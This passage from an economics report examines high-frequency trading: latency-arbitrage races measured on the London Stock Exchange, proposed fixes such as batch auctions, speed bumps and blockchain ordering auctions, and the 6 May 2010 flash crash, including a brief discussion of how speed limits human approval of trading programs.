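Each firm nevertheless has a reason to buy more speed. Say that a faster line to Chicago costs $100 a day. If a sniper is the only firm to buy it, it wins all 100 races and collects the whole $900. If all five firms buy it, each still wins 20 races but keeps $80 instead of $180. A firm that then gives up its line saves $100 but loses $180. For this reason, Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The remaining profit also attracts new firms. Once nine firms are competing, each wins $100 a day, exactly the cost of the line. Investors pay as much as before, and all of it now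 goes on equipment.

Real firms have spent heavily on such equipment. In 2010, Spread Networks laid a straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago for $300 million, which saved three milliseconds. Firms have since moved to microwave links, which are faster than cable, and put their trading programs directly onto hardware. They also rent space for their computers next to the exchange's machines.

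### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary market data cannot show whether any of this happens, because they record only changes to the order book. A successful purchase changes the book. A rival's order that arrives ten microseconds later and M's late cancellation both fail because the shares are already sold, so neither appears in the data. The data show a trade but not that four other firms tried to get in first. Researchers could estimate the profit from particular strategies. Budish and his co-authors, for example, calculated roughly $75 million a year for trades between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. But researchers did not know how many similar opportunities there were.

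Aquilina and colleagues solved this problem by using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain all these messages for the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The 2.2 billion messages include the exchange's replies to orders and cancellations that failed. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, which is effectively the finishing line of the race.

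In the study, a race occurs when at least two participants send the exchange messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeds and one fails. At least one of them must be trying to trade rather than cancel. The second message must arrive too soon after the first for its sender to have been reacting to it. This window was about 200 microseconds on average, because the exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and the fastest firms needed another 29 to respond to the result.

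The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence can't explain that many, because randomly timed messages would have produced fewer than four pairs a day even if messages up to 500 microseconds apart were counted, the maximum for a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, small delays inside the exchange's system let the later message win. Races in the average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

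Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. This fits the model, in which firms of similar speed should take turns winning while slower firms hardly compete. But M is as fast as its rivals in the example, and in London the firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers that racers took. When a race threatened their offers, these slower firms tried to cancel about 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the top six. An extension of the model allows for slow market makers. If M were slow, it would lose all 100 races, pay out $900, and break even at the same two-cent spread.

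### What the races cost investors

An average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly one race in five the winner lost money within a second, presumably because the signal had been misleading. For FTSE 100 shares, market makers lost about 1.9 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) on offers taken in races and earned 0.15 on offers taken at other times. This supports the idea that they need income from ordinary investors to cover their losses to snipers.

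Over the whole sample, race profits were 0.42 basis points of trading volume, or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. They were 0.53 basis points of the volume traded outside races. The average investor paid a little over 3 basis points to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would be about 17% cheaper without these races. This assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors, as it does in the model.

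The estimate also depends heavily on how long a race can last. The saving falls to 7% if messages have to arrive within 50 microseconds of one another, and rises to 42% if the window is three milliseconds and firms with slower equipment also count as racers.

The study estimates the total profit at stake in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It applies the relation between profits and trading volume in nine weeks of London data to other countries, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The estimate excludes futures, currencies, bonds and options. Aquilina and colleagues think the cost is too small for households saving for retirement to worry about, though large investors would notice it.

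The 17% is still a prediction about a market that nobody observed. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) came closer to observing one by using the weather as a natural experiment. Heavy rain between Chicago and the New York exchanges weakens microwave signals but does not affect cable, so it temporarily removes the fastest firms' advantage. Trading costs fell during these disruptions. The loss of the speed advantage is the likely cause, because rain along the route has little other connection to share prices. Firms could still race over cable when it rained, so the result concerns the harm done when a few firms are faster than everyone else. The harm from races between equally fast firms may be larger or smaller.

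### Measurements from 2026

Markets have become faster since the London data were collected. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) uses more than a year of data on a stock-index futures contract at CME, the Chicago exchange group. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. A trading system that Maciejewski tested needed about one microsecond to update its own copy of the order book. The study does not cover why orders arrive so close together or what anyone earned from them, so it cannot show whether the prize stayed the same as firms got faster.

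Cryptocurrency trading shows what happens when a market maker cannot compete on speed. Some of this trading goes through pools, programs that hold two currencies and calculate a price from the amounts they have left. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) compared four such pools with the large exchange Binance from June to August 2026. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, and the network these pools run on processes trades about every twelve seconds. In between, a pool cannot withdraw its offer, even if prices move elsewhere. When the market was moving in one direction, people who traded with the movement paid a spread 11.1 basis points lower than people who traded against it, because the pool was still offering a price from seconds earlier.

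Adadurov and colleagues also calculate that a market maker who updated its price every second instead of every twelve seconds would reduce the expected price movement each offer is exposed to by 84.5%. This is compatible with the claim that the prize does not shrink with speed, because only the market maker gets faster in their comparison, while snipers on a stock exchange can buy the same speed. Even the pools may gain less than this. In an earlier simulation, Adadurov and colleagues found that one-second intervals increased the number of trades exploiting price gaps between the two kinds of market by 535%, so each loss might be smaller but happen more often.

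### Didn't algorithms make trading cheaper?

Defenders of fast trading have good evidence that computers lowered the cost of trading. Hendershott and colleagues found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, and Aldridge describes the early evidence on this as largely favourable. Aquilina and colleagues also accept that the move from human to electronic trading clearly reduced costs.

Both findings can be true because they compare today's market with different alternatives. Suppose the spread on a share was 10 cents when people made the market and is 3 cents now that programs do. If the race accounts for 17% of today's spread, the spread would be about 2.5 cents without it. Automation has then saved investors 7 cents, and the race costs them half a cent. Evidence that automation narrowed spreads is a good reason not to bring back human market makers, but it does not show that the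 race is harmless.

The timing suggests that firms didn't need the race as an incentive to automate, which weakens the defence. Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms still commonly measured their speed in milliseconds around 2011, so the later improvements to microseconds seem to have come after most of the savings.

### What happened to human checks

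A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light. If a day's 537 races in a FTSE 100 share ran back to back, they would all be over before a trader could react to the first. A firm that wants to win these races cannot have a person approve individual orders. Its staff can set limits in advance, watch the results and stop the program afterwards. The exchange also runs automatic risk checks on incoming messages before it matches them.

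The London data also allow a rough estimate of the cost of requiring human approval, which the general forecasts about AI agents and oversight don't include. The most successful firm won 21% of the races, and races in UK shares were worth about £60 million a year in total. If that firm's races were of average value, requiring a person to approve each order would have cost it around £12 million a year, minus any savings on equipment.

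A firm's automatic checks are far quicker than people, but they still take time. A firm that adds a ten-microsecond check loses every race it would otherwise have won by less than that, and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Budish and colleagues argue that continuous trading gives firms a reason to sacrifice the robustness of their code for speed. They infer this from incentives, and showing how many checks firms actually removed would require the firms' internal records.

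People can still trade at their own pace. A pension fund manager who buys shares twice a week can approve every order, and the race costs the fund only a slightly wider spread. The race removed human approval from trading that reacts to public news, because nobody who waits for approval there can compete.

### Who could have stopped the race

Each firm kept the control over its own program that matters for corrigibility. It could switch the program off at any time, and it could bring back human approval if it was willing to lose the races.

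It is less clear whether anyone wanted this result. Investors get nothing for the extra cost, and in the model the trading firms would be better off if they had all stayed slow. But real races leave profits for a few very fast firms, and exchanges earn money by selling fast connections. Budish, Lee and Shim find that a better market design would benefit society greatly but the exchange that introduced it much less, and that established exchanges might even lose money because they sell speed. The race is therefore partly a conflict of interest, with the exchanges and the fastest firms profiting at investors' expense, and partly a waste that the firms impose on one another.

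Control over a single firm would have changed very little. If one sniper in the five-firm example switches off its program, the remaining four firms win 25 races each instead of 20 and make $225 a day instead of $180. M's spread stays at two cents because the numbers of investors and price jumps don't change. Inverso and colleagues make the same point more generally by treating sniping as a strategy that the rules of continuous trading make possible, rather than as a fault in any one trader. In the model, the prize disappears if the exchange treats orders that arrive almost together as simultaneous, a rule that no trading firm can introduce by changing its own program.

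## Changing market rules to end the race for speed

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions to remove the advantage of arriving first. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and clear them all at one price. Some exchanges have instead delayed certain orders, and some blockchain markets have begun to sell first place in the queue.

### How a frequent batch auction works

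*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) describes how these auctions work. The exchange divides the trading day into short intervals, say a tenth of a second each. During an interval, traders can send, change or cancel orders, but no trades happen and they can't see each other's orders. When the interval ends, the exchange works out how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price. It picks the price where the two totals cross, and everyone who trades gets that price. It then publishes the result and starts again.

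Suppose five orders arrive in one interval of 100 milliseconds:

| Firm | Order | Arrival | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy 300 at up to $10.05 | 41 ms | 300 |
| B | Buy 200 at up to $10.03 | 3 ms | 50 |
| C | Buy 200 at up to $10.03 | 97 ms | 50 |
| D | Sell 400 at $10.00 or more | 88 ms | 400 |
| E | Sell 200 at $10.06 or more | 12 ms | 0 |

At $10.04, buyers want only 300 shares and D offers 400. At $10.03, B and C will also buy, which raises demand to 700, so D can sell all 400. The price is therefore $10.03. A was willing to pay more, so it gets all 300 of its shares. B and C split the remaining 100 in proportion to the size of their orders, 50 each. In a continuous market, B would have bought all 100 and C none, because B's order arrived 94 milliseconds earlier.

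The same procedure protects the market maker M from sniping. When news raises the value of M's shares from $10.00 to $10.10, M has until the end of the interval to cancel its old offer at $10.01, so a rival gains nothing by reacting ten microseconds faster. If M misses the deadline, its four rivals still have to outbid one another. A bid of $10.01 loses to one of $10.05, which loses to one of $10.09, so M ends up selling for close to $10.10.

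### What a head start is still worth

Speed still matters at the end of an interval. If news breaks just before the deadline, a fast firm can get its order into the current auction while a slower one has to wait for the next. Mavroudis (2019), in *Libra*, calculates how often this happens if news is equally likely at any moment. If one trader is d behind the other and the interval lasts L, both orders land in the same auction with probability (L − d)/L. Each trader then has an even chance, so

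slower trader's chance of winning = ½ · (L − d)/L.

A trader who is one millisecond behind wins 25% of races when the batching interval is two milliseconds and about 33% when it is three. Mavroudis sees this as a weakness of batching, because the faster trader still wins at least two-thirds of the races.

However, the gaps between firms that actually race are usually much smaller than a millisecond. The most common winning margin in London was 5 to 10 microseconds. If auctions run every 100 milliseconds, a firm with a 10-microsecond lead gets into an auction alone only once in 10,000 races, and the slower firm wins 49.995% of the time. Hardly any firm would pay for a new microwave link to gain such a small advantage.

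Traders can also try to exploit the rules of the auction. They may hold back their orders until just before the deadline to use the latest news, or ask for more shares than they want. In the example, C would get 75 of the last 100 shares instead of 50 if it asked for 600. But if D offered more shares, C might have to buy all 600.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best field evidence comes from Taiwan's switch from batch auctions to continuous trading. Until March 2020, Taiwan was the only one of the world's twenty largest stock markets that traded mainly through batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. On 23 March it moved all its shares to continuous trading (Taiwan Stock Exchange, *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*, 2024). Nearly all trading in these shares took place on that one exchange, so the change affected the whole market at once.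 However, its effects are harder to isolate because it came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when markets everywhere were in turmoil.

Two studies each compare Taiwan with a different market to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, and they reach opposite conclusions. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, pair each of Taiwan's 100 largest companies with a similar Korean one. They compare the three months to January 2020 with May to July, which leaves out the worst of the turmoil. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong over the years before and after the switch. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has an interest in the outcome.

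| After the switch | Compared with Korea | Compared with Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1%, or about 1.1 basis points | Down 0.08 to 0.2 basis points (Taiwan only) |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across five price levels |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

The Korean comparison is more convincing on trading costs. Indriawan and colleagues measure how far the price of each trade was from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. For the auction period, they reconstruct that midpoint from the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities uses rougher methods. Its lower estimate uses the size of two-minute price movements as a substitute for the spread. Its higher estimate is based on how far into the order book an average-sized order would have to reach, and by a similar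 measure it finds spreads about 8% narrower for the 30 most-traded shares. But it measures that distance from the auction price before the switch and from the midpoint afterwards, so the two periods are not strictly comparable. Its figure for volume is also too high, because it subtracts Hong Kong's growth of 80% from Taiwan's growth of 95%. Taiwan's volume grew only about 8% relative to Hong Kong's. Its strongest evidence is the number of shares on offer, which hardly changed in Hong Kong even though trading there also grew rapidly.

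The details of the Korean comparison fit the theory of sniping. Market makers lost 36.4% more to prices moving against them just after a trade. The rest of the trading cost, which covers market makers' other expenses and their profit, fell by 10.9%, possibly because they can now sell unwanted shares at once instead of holding them until the next auction. For the least-traded third of the companies, the two effects cancelled out, so trading became no more expensive.

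Small companies may have gained from the switch. Aldridge reports that Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found better liquidity and more accurate prices in the shares of small and mid-sized companies after it, although fast traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. In a 2020 draft, two of the three economists had found lower spreads under batching. The later result is compatible with that of Indriawan and colleagues, who studied only the largest companies, where races are likely to be most common.

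None of this shows how auctions of a tenth of a second would work, because Taiwan's interval was fifty times as long. The exchange had cut the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this improved the market overall. Five seconds may still have been too long for many shares. Taiwan also taxes every sale of shares, at 30 basis points for most sellers and 15 for market makers. This discourages the frequent small trades that fast firms make elsewhere, so the effect of batching in London or New York could be quite different.

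### Periodic auctions in Europe

European exchanges run periodic auctions, which last less than a second, but only alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew quickly in 2018, after new EU rules capped dark trading (trading on venues that do not display their orders). Markets Media's *ESMA Reviews Periodic Auctions* (2018) reported complaints to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, that traders might be using the auctions to get around the cap. By January 2019, the auctions handled about 1.5% of European share trading.

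*Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) links the auctions to smaller losses for market makers when they trade with better-informed or faster traders. But this benefit was much smaller than the harm to liquidity from the cap on dark trading. In another study, summarised by Eibelshäuser and Smetak, Zhang and Ibikunle found that more trading moved to the auctions when sniping increased, and they suggest that slower traders were looking for safety.

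An investor in Europe can therefore avoid the race by choosing an auction, but the race continues in the main, continuous market. The auctions also depend on that market for their prices. According to Aldridge, ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders in them were tied to a reference price from elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. If every exchange switched to auctions, there would be no continuous price to copy, so Europe's experience is of little use for predicting what would happen.

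### Delaying some or all orders

A speed bump is a small deliberate delay that an exchange applies to some or all orders. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. An equal delay does not change who arrives first, because a sniper who is ten microseconds ahead of M's cancellation is still ten microseconds ahead after both have waited. Mavroudis therefore argues that a constant delay protects market makers from sniping only if some messages are exempt from it. It can also help if the exchange automatically adjusts an order's price while the sniper is waiting.

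Random delays work only slightly better than equal ones. Suppose each order waits for a random time of up to two milliseconds, and one trader is a millisecond behind. The faster trader still wins 87.5% of the races. The slower trader wins one in eight, half as often as in a batch auction with a two-millisecond interval. Mavroudis says the faster trader wins 75%, but this leaves out the races it wins when both orders land in the same one-millisecond window. Traders can also send many copies of the same order and hope that one gets a short delay.

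A more targeted rule delays only orders that would take an existing offer. If those orders wait three milliseconds and cancellations do not, M escapes the snipers unless it is more than three milliseconds slower than they are. M then has little reason to buy faster equipment to defend itself, though it may still want to be early in the queue with new offers. Ordinary investors' purchases also have to wait, and M can withdraw its offer in the meantime, so investors can be less sure of getting the shares they see on the screen.

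A delay on one exchange can also affect others. In a model by Brolley and Cimon that Adadurov and colleagues describe, the delay concentrates informed trading on the faster exchange. Market makers there would need wider spreads to cover their losses, and some of the gain on the slower exchange would come at the expense of these market makers.

The data company Refinitiv tried combining delay and batching in its currency market. Under its system, Libra, the first order at a given price starts a timer of a few milliseconds, and other orders at that price join it until the timer runs out. The exchange then puts the waiting firms in random order and processes one order from each in turn, so a firm cannot improve its chances by sending duplicates. The exchange processes cancellations immediately. Because the timer starts with the first order, a delay of only one millisecond is enough to give a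 firm that is one millisecond behind an even chance.

Mavroudis reports results from two years of trading. The share of trades that M and other market makers avoided because their cancellation overtook a sniper's order rose from 0.5% to just over 1%. But firms still competed in about 10% of attempts to take an offer, as before. Libra seems to have protected some market makers without reducing how often firms chased the same offers. The study has no comparison market, and one of its two authors worked for Refinitiv.

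Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, suggests instead letting investors choose when exchanges execute their orders. When an investor buys the same asset in New York and Chicago, one order may arrive first and alert a fast firm, which then buys in the other city before the second order gets there. Kuhle calculates that this would happen to 96% of such trades sent from Albany, New York. If both exchanges offered to execute the orders 150 milliseconds after they were sent, over 99% of these trades would go through together. This would let investors protect themselves, but it would not help M when public news makes its offers out of date, because that race does not start with an investor's split order.

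### Selling the first place on blockchains

Ethereum, the blockchain that the currency pools run on, already processes trades in batches called blocks, yet traders still compete to be first. The trades in a block take place one after another at different prices, so their order matters. For example, a large purchase in a pool pushes the pool's price above the price elsewhere, and whoever trades next can profit from the gap. Programs watch pending trades, which are often public, and compete for the next place. Adadurov and colleagues cite an estimate that traders made $540 million over 32 months from opportunities that depended on the order of transactions. Just over half of that came from price gaps between exchanges that run on blockchains.

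This competition also burdens the network with messages and failed transactions. Services such as MEV Blocker and MEV-Share therefore moved the competition to separate channels, where programs compete for the place directly after a customer's trade. Ethereum then needs to process only the winner's transaction (Macpherson, 2024, *Do backrun auctions protect traders?*).

In Macpherson's model, a winner could still harm customers. If no program expects to win two places in a row, each winner returns the pool to the outside market price and the next customer trades at that price. But a program that wins the places before and after a customer's purchase can push the price up first and then sell at a profit. A ban on consecutive wins would be hard to enforce because one firm can take part under several names. The paper estimates how far prices could move in theory but doesn't measure customers'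 actual losses.

Auctioning the right to trade first reduces waste, but investors may pay as much as before. In the earlier example with M and its four rivals, snipers could win up to $900 a day from M. If the exchange sold the right to go first, firms would bid for it instead of buying faster lines. M would still face the same losses and need its two-cent spread, unless the exchange passed the proceeds to market makers. Adadurov and colleagues mention two blockchain designs that return auction money to the people who fund a pool. Without such a return, as Aldridge argues, the profit goes to whoever controls the queue, which on Ethereum is the firm that assembles the block.

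### The case for continuous trading

Supporters of continuous trading say investors need to know immediately whether an order has gone through. Citadel Securities argues that uncertainty between auctions makes it harder for traders to correct wrong prices, and Aldridge adds that no new trade price can form until the next auction. How much this matters depends on the interval between auctions. An order that arrives at a random moment waits half the interval on average. That average wait was 2.5 seconds in Taiwan, but it would be 50 milliseconds with auctions every 100 milliseconds.

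Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took a sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions one second apart. The trades and prices were nearly the same as in the continuous market. This suggests that the delay itself does little harm, although traders would probably send different orders if the rules changed.

Eibelshäuser and Smetak raise a less obvious problem that arises when some traders have private information. Suppose a share is worth $10, and each buy order signals good news that adds $1 to the share's expected value. A seller offers two shares in an auction, and either one or two buyers will arrive, with equal probability. One would expect competition to force the seller to ask $11 for the first share and $12 for the second, leaving no profit on average.

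The seller can ask $11.50 for the first share. If one buyer arrives, the seller makes 50 cents. If two arrive, both shares sell for $12, which is what they are worth. Suppose a rival offers a share for $11.20. The rival makes 20 cents if one buyer arrives. If two arrive, they buy the rival's share and the seller's first share at an auction price of $11.50 each, and the rival loses 50 cents on a share worth $12. On average the rival loses money, so it has no reason to undercut the seller. In a continuous market, a seller could fill the first order at $11 and raise the price before the second arrived.

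Eibelshäuser and Smetak find that batching can therefore cost investors more than continuous trading if trading is frequent and private information is relatively common. In their model, the extra cost disappears if traders can make their prices depend on how many more shares buyers want than sellers offer. The objection therefore applies to the standard version of the auction rather than to batching in general.

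### Why exchanges did not adopt batching

Unlike the port operator in the haulage example, who had no reason to want a crowded queue, stock exchanges benefit from the race because, as Budish, Lee and Shim argue, they earn money from selling speed. An exchange that switched to the new design alone would lose that income at once, and if the design attracted investors, its competitors could copy it.

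Exchanges also earn fees on trading volume, and Indriawan and colleagues point out that sniping adds to that volume. In their comparison with Korea, Taiwan's volume rose even though trading became more expensive. The Taiwan Stock Exchange presented a rise of more than 80% in the value of trading as a success of the new rules, but trading in Hong Kong, which made no such change, grew by about as much in the year after Taiwan's switch.

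In the United States, the exchange company Cboe got approval in 2021 to run batch auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there too. Regulators could require all exchanges to switch to batch auctions together, but they do not agree that speed is a problem. When regulators allowed the Intercontinental Exchange to introduce a three-millisecond delay in 2019, the commissioners who objected argued that "risk (and reward) move at the speed of information".

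No large stock exchange has made auctions of less than a second its main way of trading. Taiwan's auctions covered a whole market and seem to have reduced sniping in its largest shares, but they were slow. Europe's are fast, but traders who want to race can stay in the continuous market. Traders can also avoid a speed bump if only one of many exchanges has it, and selling first place makes them compete on money instead of speed. A fair test of the original proposal would need a rule that binds exchanges as well as trading firms.

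## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the Treasury market on 15 October 2014

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. It does all its damage in one afternoon, whereas the race for speed adds a little to the cost of every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share prices had been falling since the morning because of worries about Greek government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. they fell another 5 to 6% in under five minutes, and they had regained most of that loss by shortly after 3 p.m.

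The fullest account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a September 2010 joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses exchange records that link each trade to an account to study the futures market.

### From 2:32 to 2:45 in the futures market

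The steep fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago and worth $50 times the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. It set no minimum price and no minimum duration for the sale. The joint report does not name the company, but news reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas (CNNMoney, 2010). The firm said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

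Standing offers to buy E-minis had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, less than the fund was about to sell. In the first few minutes, high-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Other traders bought E-minis and immediately sold shares, or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the futures had become slightly cheaper than the underlying shares. This arbitrage spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

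High-frequency firms profit by reselling quickly, and they avoid large holdings. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund for the same few buyers, and the E-mini fell by about 3%. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The joint report calls this a "hot-potato" effect, because the firms were mostly passing the same contracts to one another. The price fell another 1.7% in those 14 seconds.

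According to passages of the joint report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45:28. Standing offers to buy then covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the beginning of the day.

### Selling a fixed share of volume

Trading volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can be very different from how many contracts people want to keep. A 9% limit based on volume can therefore be less cautious than it sounds, even though it keeps a program's sales small when the market is quiet.

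Suppose that everyone apart from the fund trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and fast traders then resell each of those contracts k times within the minute. If V is this minute's volume and V′ is the volume of the minute before, then

V = 10,000 + 0.09 · (1 + k) · V′.

The table shows how many contracts the program sells in each of its first five minutes, starting from a volume of 10,000.

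| Resales of each contract (k) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| **5** | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 |
| **12** | 900 | 1,953 | 3,185 | 4,626 | 6,313 |

If the first buyers keep their contracts, the program's own sales raise volume slightly and its pace settles at 989 contracts a minute. If each contract is resold five times, the pace levels off at about 1,957. With twelve resales, every 100 contracts traded in one minute lead to another 117 in the next, so the pace keeps rising until the program has nothing left to sell. The pace stops levelling off at a little over ten resales. The number of people who want to hold the contracts is the same in every row.

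The real market was more complicated than this, but the joint report found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The company had made one other sale of similar size in the previous twelve months. That time it used both human traders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

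### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, CME Group's automatic Stop Logic system halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The system guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each stop order that executes can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points at once, the exchange stops matching orders for a few seconds. Traders can still send and cancel orders during the pause, so new offers to buy can collect before trading resumes.

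The E-mini had dropped to 1,056 just before the pause. It reopened at almost the same price, steadied, and soon began to climb. CME Group (2010) said in its response to the joint report that Stop Logic and its other controls had worked as designed.

The market turned within seconds of the pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped. It plausibly did so by giving slower buyers, including people, a moment to enter the market while the price was standing still. The fall did not end because the fund ran out of contracts to sell, since it still had about 40,000 left. It sold them by about 2:51, at more than 7,000 a minute compared with 2,600 a minute before the pause, and prices rose throughout.

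However, Stop Logic acts only when prices are falling unusually fast, which may also be when they are closest to rebounding, because a 5% discount attracts buyers. A pause could therefore look effective even if it did nothing. A single event cannot show whether the E-mini would have rebounded a minute later without the pause. CME's system stopped trading in share-index contracts eight times in 2010, and comparing such cases with equally steep falls that had no pause would be more informative. The joint report's sequence of events supports the claim that the pause ended the fall at that moment, but it is much weaker evidence that the fall would otherwise have continued for long.

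### Shares for one cent

The pause applied to futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. By then, many trading firms had withdrawn. Their programs stopped automatically when prices moved beyond limits the firms had set, and staff then had to judge whether the price data were reliable, how much more risk they could take and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms returned with wider spreads or smaller offers, and a significant number stayed out completely. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges, which added sellers where there were hardly any buyers.

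The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share whose price moved too quickly, but it could not make other exchanges do the same. According to CME Group, the exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders then went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers and did not necessarily slow trading as well. Procter & Gamble, which had been trading at around $60, fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15. Accenture, which closed the day at about $41, traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened.

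Some Accenture shares sold for a cent on 6 May 2010, though nobody thought they were worth so little. Exchanges required market makers to keep offers to buy and sell in place at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply with stub quotes, which were placeholder offers at prices such as $0.01 to buy or $100,000 to sell. An investor's order to sell at the market price is matched with the highest offer to buy, however low that is. Once the serious offers had gone, only the stub quotes were left. Some purchases went through at close to $100,000 for the same reason.

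Such trades were a small part of the afternoon's volume. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Programs that followed their instructions

None of this required a program to malfunction. The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, as the fund had instructed. High-frequency programs kept their holdings small, and arbitrage programs bought whatever was cheaper and sold whatever was more expensive. Market makers' programs stopped trading at the limits their owners had set, and the exchanges matched sellers with the best remaining offers to buy, including those at one cent.

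The automatic stops pose the biggest problem for anyone who relies on per-agent control. Firms have them to limit their own losses in a falling market. But when a firm stops its program, it also removes its offers to buy, so the next seller gets a lower price, which may push another firm past its own limit. Although each stop was prudent for the firm that used it, together the stops left investors trading against placeholder quotes.

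### What fast traders do in extreme moves

Kirilenko and colleagues compared E-mini trading on 6 May with the three days before it and classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These traders had no formal duty to provide liquidity. The researchers found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. They bought from the large sellers at first, then resold within minutes, as usual.

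The same behaviour can have different effects in different conditions. On an ordinary day, quick resale passes contracts from a seller to a buyer who arrives slightly later. On 6 May the later buyer did not arrive. The high-frequency firms held 3,300 contracts, about 4% of what the fund wanted to sell, and when they reduced that holding they added to the selling.

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, looked for a more general pattern in Nasdaq trading from 2008 and 2009. They took the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price movements in each share and checked whether high-frequency firms traded with or against them. When only one share moved sharply, these firms on average absorbed other traders' orders, which steadied the price. When several shares moved sharply at once, the firms traded more with the movements than against them.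 The study found little evidence that the firms had started the movements.

Limited capital is a likely reason for the difference. A firm can afford to buy one falling share because gains elsewhere will probably cover a mistake, but if fifty shares fall together, it faces fifty possible losses at once. High-frequency firms therefore seem to be useful when a few shares fall and unreliable when the whole market does, as it did on the afternoon of 6 May.

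### Was one seller to blame?

The joint report puts the fund's program near the start of its account of the crash. CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. In a separate letter, CME Group said about 1.6 million contracts traded between 2 and 3 p.m., which makes the fund's share of that hour less than 5%. The exchange had an interest in defending its customer and its market, but the figures are not in dispute.

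They are a poor measure of pressure on the price, though, because much of the volume consisted of fast traders exchanging contracts among themselves, as in the worked example. A $4.1 billion sale was very large compared with the $2.65 billion of standing offers to buy.

The effect of the sale's speed is harder to judge. Inverso and colleagues describe the square-root law, under which an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far on average, and how a trader splits the order matters little. If this held on 6 May, selling over five hours instead of twenty minutes would not have helped much. But the law describes averages, and it may not have held when the buy side of the E-mini book was almost empty. The company's earlier sale was about as large and much slower, and it did not cause a comparable crash. Conditions were calmer then, however, so the comparison does not prove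 that speed mattered on 6 May.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Sellers were having trouble finding buyers before the program had made most of its sales, and in his account the sale shocked an already nervous market.

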